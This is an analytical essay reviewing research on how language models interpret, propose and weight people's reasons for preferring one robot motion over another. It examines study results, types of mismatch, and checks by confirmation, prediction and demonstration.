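A person's stated reason for a choice can be true but too vague for a robot to use. Someone who picks the slow, distant path and says "it was careful around my things" may be right about why they chose it, but the explanation doesn't specify which things they mean, or whether "careful" refers to distance, speed or the tilt of the cup. Researchers now often use a language model to try to work out these details.

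Language models can interpret a reason that a person gave, by matching the person's words to features the robot can measure. They can also propose a reason that nobody gave, for example by comparing two motions and suggesting why someone might prefer one of them. Researchers can check an interpretation against what the person wrote, but they have no such text for a proposed reason, which can sound sensible and have nothing to do with the person's choice.

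### From a sentence to a feature

Holk and colleagues tested the first job in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to reach a star without disturbing three people. After choosing between two clips, participants could type why they preferred one. The program sent this text to GPT-4, along with a short description of the robot's task and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. GPT-4 named the features that the text mentioned and labelled each for whether the robot had behaved well and whether the feature's value was high or low. For a remark that the robot was less close to hitting someone and moved at a slower pace, GPT-4 labelled distance to people as good and high, and speed as good and low.

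Next, the program searched the preferred clip for the stretch where each feature was highest or lowest. In this case, it would pick out when the robot was farthest from people and when it was slowest. Training fit the reward model to the choices as usual, but also raised the reward for stretches marked good and lowered it for stretches marked bad. The reasons let the model learn from specific moments within a clip, as well as from the choice between whole clips.

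This procedure may pick the wrong moment, though. If someone says a robot arm "slowed down near the laptop", it would find the slowest stretch of the clip, which might be when the arm sets down the cup.

Forty people recruited online took part, of whom 20 wrote reasons for their choices and 20 only made choices. Each person saw 20 pairs of clips and chose neither clip 13.75 percent of the time on average. People in the first group explained 61.44 percent of their preferences, which comes to about 210 written reasons. The researchers had told them to leave the box blank if they were unsure why they preferred a clip, so some blanks may mean the person was unsure, while others may come from people saving effort.

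Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of a human labeller who read the same text. They do not state how many reasons they checked, but the percentages suggest a small sample.

| What GPT-4 identified | Matched the labeller | Smallest count that fits | False positives | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 85.71% | 30 of 35 | 11.54% | 3 of 26 |
| Good or bad | 77.14% | 27 of 35 | 13.04% | 3 of 23 |
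| High or low | 80% | 28 of 35 | 8% | 2 of 25 |

For features, a false positive means GPT-4 named one the person never mentioned. If the sample was 35, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 71 to 94 percent for feature accuracy and about 4 to 29 percent for the false positive rate. The labeller was also someone other than the writer, so the figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with another reader, not how often either understood the writer.

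Most of GPT-4's errors fitted the description of the robot's task. Holk and colleagues find this partly reassuring, and report that the error rate drops to low single digits once they take the task into account. That standard may be reasonable for a robot that needs to fill gaps in its instructions, but it is a poor way to find out why a particular person made a particular choice, because it counts the robot's goal as the person's reason. When the aim is to personalise the robot, Holk and colleagues suggest telling the language model not to infer reasons from the task.

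GPT-4 misread speed most often, perhaps because a fast robot reaches the goal sooner while a slow one feels safer. It labelled "moved at a slower pace" as good and low in one case and as bad and high in another. The second label would still teach the robot to slow down, because the program would find the fastest stretch of the clip and lower its reward. A label of "good and high" would teach the robot the opposite of what the person said.

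The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone. This early result is encouraging for interpreting reasons. But Holk and colleagues did not test shuffled reasons, so, as with the tags in Nayak and colleagues' off-road study, some of the gain might have come from extra training signal of any kind.

Doing this job well also has practical benefits. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) turns spoken or written feedback from people with paralysis into rules for an assistive robot. In a study with ten participants, giving feedback in ordinary language took significantly less physical and mental effort than the traditional method.

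### Filling in what the person left out

Many instructions require a language model both to interpret a person's words and to propose what they left out. When someone says "Stay away", for example, the model must propose what the robot should stay away from. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues had a language model mark which of the numbers describing a scene matter to an instruction, and measured how accurate those marks were.

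| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

With clear instructions, the model marked everything that mattered, but about a fifth of what it marked was irrelevant. Clarifying an ambiguous instruction removed many irrelevant numbers, but the model also missed slightly more of the ones that mattered, probably because a wrong guess, such as "Stay away from the table", excludes the object the person meant.

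The language model used a demonstration to clarify each vague instruction, and its clarifications were right 76.4 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 42 percent of the time, since there were three possible objects when the instruction left out the object and two possible directions when it left out the direction. The researchers made these instructions by deleting words from clear ones, but real users can be vague in other ways, such as by saying "Careful!"

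The approach needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that did not mark relevant numbers. Each simulated user liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, so the true reasons were always among those the language model could find. In a test with a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of preferences the researchers had assigned. The reward learned with the language model's markings reduced regret (how far the chosen motion fell short of the best available) by 44.8 percent. Perfect markings reduced it by 59.4 percent, so errors in the language model's markings removed about a quarter of the possible gain.

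*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further beyond the person's words. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", its method, FLEX, gives the robot a feature for distance from the laptop, then widens it to cover all electronics and removes a feature about a nearby bowl. The first step interprets what the person said, but the second proposes a preference they didn't state. Many people would want the robot to avoid their phone too. Someone else may care only about the laptop and be happy for the arm to take a shortcut over an old calculator.

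Twelve people used FLEX and two other methods to correct a simulated arm, and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent. But the researchers had assigned the preferences, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee, and showed participants the path they should aim for. The assigned preference therefore made it correct to widen "laptop" to "electronics". The researchers acknowledge that relying on a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

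### Turning wishes into weights

Even a correct reason doesn't specify how much of one goal a robot should give up for another. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* uses language models to set these trade-offs for a mobile robot. One model describes the scene from a camera image. Another turns the user's wish into a rule for that kind of scene, such as keeping farther from people in the kitchen. A third step turns the rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

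Twenty-four people looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described how they would want a robot to move there. The researchers asked them to cover the same four topics as the weights, so the study did not test what happens when someone cares about something else. Participants then rated the output of two language models on seven-point scales, giving average scores of 6.35 and 6.08 to the rules and 5.88 and 5.29 to the explanations of those rules. These high ratings suggest that people recognised their own wishes, but participants judged only text, not a robot's behaviour.

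The researchers compared the weights with targets they had written for 27 scenes. The average error was 0.10 for the best language model and 0.44 for the worst, which is nearly the difference between ignoring a feature and giving it medium importance. These errors measure only how closely the language models agreed with the researchers about what a wish implied, since participants never said how they would trade one feature against another.

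In separate tests, a real robot did respond to the weights. When the researchers asked it to keep as far from people as possible in a home kitchen, its average distance rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. Its average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres a second. A user who had asked only for more distance might not consider that a fair interpretation of the request.

A language model may also lack a single stable set of trade-offs. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for one item and $7 for another, it should also estimate that $3 would exactly compensate them for swapping the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single scoring function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. A language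 model's answers may therefore imply different weights depending on how a program asks, much as the gamblers' prices contradicted their choices.

### Reasons nobody gave

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, leave human preferences out altogether. They train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The researchers fixed three objectives in advance: following the commanded velocity, staying stable, and moving smoothly. For each objective, GPT-5-mini compares two trajectories, each described by numbers from six moments, and picks the better one. A reward model learns a separate score for each objective. On flat ground and hills, the total is:

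score = 1.5 × velocity + 1.0 × stability + 0.1 × smoothness

The researchers set these weights by hand and raised the last one to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. At each step, the robot's reward is the increase in the total since the previous step.

Chen and colleagues tested the judgements by comparing them with the matching parts of an expert's reward formula. Over 100 pairs, GPT-5-mini agreed with the formula 88 percent of the time on velocity, 76 percent on stability and 98 percent on smoothness. When it gave one overall verdict, it agreed with the full formula 63 percent of the time. A language model may judge named parts more reliably than whole motions, though the two tests used different standards. The trained robots followed commands about as well as robots trained on the expert's formula, and sometimes better.

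This result is useful to an engineer who wants a robot to walk properly, but it doesn't show how people's preferences divide, because nobody compared the robot's gaits. The researchers chose the objectives, wrote the instructions and set the weights. People who write their own axes, as the annotators in the toast study did, at least choose what to judge.

An axis can also cover more than its name suggests. Under the smoothness instruction, GPT-5-mini should prefer smaller changes in the commands to the robot's joints, but it should also prefer less stumbling, and severe stumbling "should dominate the decision". A jerky robot that stays on its feet should therefore beat a smooth one that trips badly. The velocity instruction includes a rule about which feet should touch the ground together. Under the same instruction, very small errors "should still be slightly preferred over perfect tracking",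 which is probably a mistake but would reward slightly inaccurate tracking.

Mixing smoothness with stumbling makes one of the main findings hard to interpret. The robot learned almost nothing from velocity and stability alone, and did best with all three objectives. Chen and colleagues take this as support for including each one, but the improvement could have come from penalising stumbles, with smoothness making little difference. The high agreement on smoothness can't settle this, because the expert's formula has a term for smooth actions but none for stumbling.

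*GIFT* (2026) prompts a language model more directly for a person's motives. It gives the model a robot's default motion and the one a person preferred, and asks for "human-like motivations", such as wanting to keep food away from sharp tools. The prompt rules out generic answers, such as that the person prefers to avoid objects. Specific answers are more useful when the robot meets new objects, but the model has to give one even when the motion fits several motives. For example, someone who just wants the middle of the table clear might also prefer a path that keeps a knife away from an apple.

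### How a proposed list can miss the person's reasons

When a language model splits a person's preference into reasons, the result can differ from what the person had in mind in at least six ways. In each row below, the person is thinking about a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee.

| Mismatch | What the person has in mind | What the language model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A missing reason | Stay away from the laptop and keep the cup level | Stay away from the laptop |
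| An invented reason | Stay away from the laptop | Stay away from the laptop and finish quickly |
| A wrong direction | Come close enough for me to take the cup | Keep your distance from me |
| A wrong weight | Be quick, and use distance only to break ties | Distance matters three times as much as quickness |
| A wrong measurement | Slow down near the laptop | Keep the average speed low |
| A typical person's reason | Protect the drawing next to the laptop | Protect the laptop |

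Leaving a reason off the language model's list may do little harm if the robot can still learn about it from the person's choices. It does more harm if the program treats everything outside the list as irrelevant, as some methods do with features a person doesn't mention. Getting the direction of a reason wrong is usually worse than leaving it out, because the robot will work against what the person wants.

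A language model that has found the right features still seems likely to give them the wrong weights. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three language models judged the same 500 pairs of attempts at data analysis. The models agreed with the people's votes only 66 to 67 percent of the time. People leaned towards faster work and reports with more visual material, while the models more often favoured attempts that used more tools and produced more files. Random inconsistency in people's votes could explain some of the disagreement, but not a steady lean towards particular features. The leanings may differ for robot motions, so these results show only that the problem can occur.

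When a language model gives the typical person's reason instead of the user's own, the mismatch is the hardest kind to notice because the typical reason is often correct. Suppose 80 percent of people who choose the distant path want to protect the laptop, and 20 percent want to protect a drawing beside it. A model that always gives the laptop as the reason will be right for the first group and wrong for the second every time, and more data from the majority won't correct those errors.

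*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared the reasons people gave for preferring one design with the reasons language models produced. People often pointed to a specific difference, such as whether an element was on the left or the right, while the models tended to cite general ideas such as clarity. Adding a detailed description of the person to the prompt did not systematically improve the preferences the models generated.

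### Helping people notice, or putting words in their mouths

The best argument for proposing reasons is that people overlook things they care about, as the students in Bond and colleagues' study did when they listed their objectives. A language model could generate a question from a scene, such as "Does it matter how close the cup comes to the drawing?", and this may be enough for the person to realise that it does. People can also recognise a reason on a list without having to put it into words themselves.

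It helps if the language model asks the user a question instead of stating an answer. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) use a language model to find how example options differ, such as in temperature for drinks. The model then asks the user about any differences that the conversation has not settled. One participant, asked about snacks, explained that they were on a diet but liked sweet things, so fruit was better than crisps. A ready-made list containing "healthy" and "sweet" might not have captured how the two reasons combined.

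People may accept any reason that sounds plausible. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, asked 216 people to rate explanations for film recommendations. A language model wrote some of these without any information about the viewer's tastes or how the film was chosen, so it invented the reasons. The invented explanations received the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for short explanations based on the real path from the viewer to the film.

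It is safer to conclude that people did not mark explanations down for being false than that they prefer invented reasons. The short explanations may have been rated lower because they were short, since longer ones generally got higher ratings. The other three kinds of explanation scored between 3.49 and 3.57, close to the invented ones. Participants also judged recommendations based on a viewing history that the researchers supplied, and they might have noticed mistakes if the explanations had described their own tastes.

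A reason that a language model proposes will often be true of the robot clips, even when it isn't why the person chose the clip they did. If someone picked a path for its smoothness and it was also farther from the laptop, they have no obvious ground for rejecting "it stayed farther from the laptop". The experiments on choice blindness suggest that some people would go on to defend that reason. Accepting it could also shape their later choices, which would then support a reason that the language model had given them.

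### Confirmation, prediction and demonstration

Researchers can check a proposed reason by asking the person to confirm it, testing whether it predicts choices the program has not seen, or comparing it with a demonstration of what the person wants. Each method is good at finding different mistakes.

| Mismatch | Confirmation by the person | Prediction of unseen choices | A new demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
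| A missing reason | Finds it only if the person thinks of it | Finds it if the feature decides some choices | Finds it if the scene makes the feature matter |
| An invented reason | May miss it if it sounds sensible | Finds it if it conflicts with the real reasons | Finds it if the person visibly ignores it |
| A wrong direction | Usually finds it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| A wrong weight | Often misses it | Finds it in close trade-offs | May find it |
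| A wrong measurement | Often misses it, because the words are right | Finds it where the words and the measurement disagree | Finds it where the words and the measurement disagree |
| A typical person's reason | May miss it | Finds it once the objects are apart | Finds it once the objects are apart |

It is easy to ask people whether proposed reasons describe them, but their agreement is only a rough test of accuracy. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, 30 participants answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences, and 96.7 percent agreed that the resulting rules represented them accurately. The rules picked the preferred option in 84.0 percent of familiar situations and 87.3 percent of new ones. People may be right to endorse rules that fail about one time in seven, especially as their own answers would not be perfectly consistent. But accuracy in the familiar situations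 varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so some people probably endorsed rules that were much less accurate than average.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran the largest test of proposed reasons on real people, in which 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. A language model wrote reasons for picking each option in a set of sample pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each participant made 20 choices. A program used some of these choices to estimate how much each dimension mattered to that person, then used the estimates to predict the rest.

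The proposed dimensions predicted unseen choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This is good evidence that a language model can find features that matter to people's choices, but weaker evidence that it can find their reasons, because ten unnamed principal components predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions. For dilemmas, the named dimensions predicted better than the principal components.

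After each choice, some participants also saw three suggested inferences, such as that they loved emotional depth, and could keep or remove each one. The program had picked the dimensions on which the two options differed most. The table shows how this feedback changed prediction accuracy and how much people preferred a summary of their tastes that used it. Zero means no preference between the summaries.

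| | Change in accuracy | Preference for the summary that used the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Films | −0.7 points | +1.07 |

Confirmation added real information for dilemmas but did not improve predictions for films, though people liked the resulting film summaries even more. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings they chose afterwards, while participants judged summaries made with the original settings. Still, a person's approval of a summary is not a substitute for testing whether it predicts what they choose.

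Asking for more than a yes or no may improve accuracy. When other participants could adjust each inference on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love", accuracy rose by 2.6 points for films and 2.3 for dilemmas. Both kinds of feedback helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is also when a robot would most need feedback.

Prediction is a better test of whether a proposed reason is useful, but a wrong reason can also predict choices well. Suppose a person always chooses the path farther from the laptop, and that path is the slower one in 90 of 100 test pairs. A robot that believes the person simply prefers slower paths will predict 90 percent of the choices correctly. All ten errors will be in pairs where the slower path is nearer the laptop, so researchers should report those pairs separately or change one feature at a time. They should also test reasons that the language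 model proposed for other people. If those predict this person's choices equally well, the program has learned what people typically want but little about this person.

Demonstrations let people show what they want without having to name it. If a language model proposes that someone wants to protect the laptop, researchers can move the laptop away from the drawing and ask the person to guide the arm again. A person who cares about the drawing will still steer around the drawing. The second demonstration is essential because a demonstration used to form an interpretation can't also be an independent check on it. In *Masked IRL*, for example, Hwang and colleagues use a demonstration to work out what an unclear instruction means.

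Demonstrations have problems too. Like corrections made by hand, they change several features at once, and people may not be skilled enough to produce the motion they want. Some people also want a robot, such as a self-driving car, to behave differently from how they would. A demonstration can test a proposed reason only if it expresses the person's own preference, but in the real-robot tests of both *Masked IRL* and FLEX, experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had assigned.
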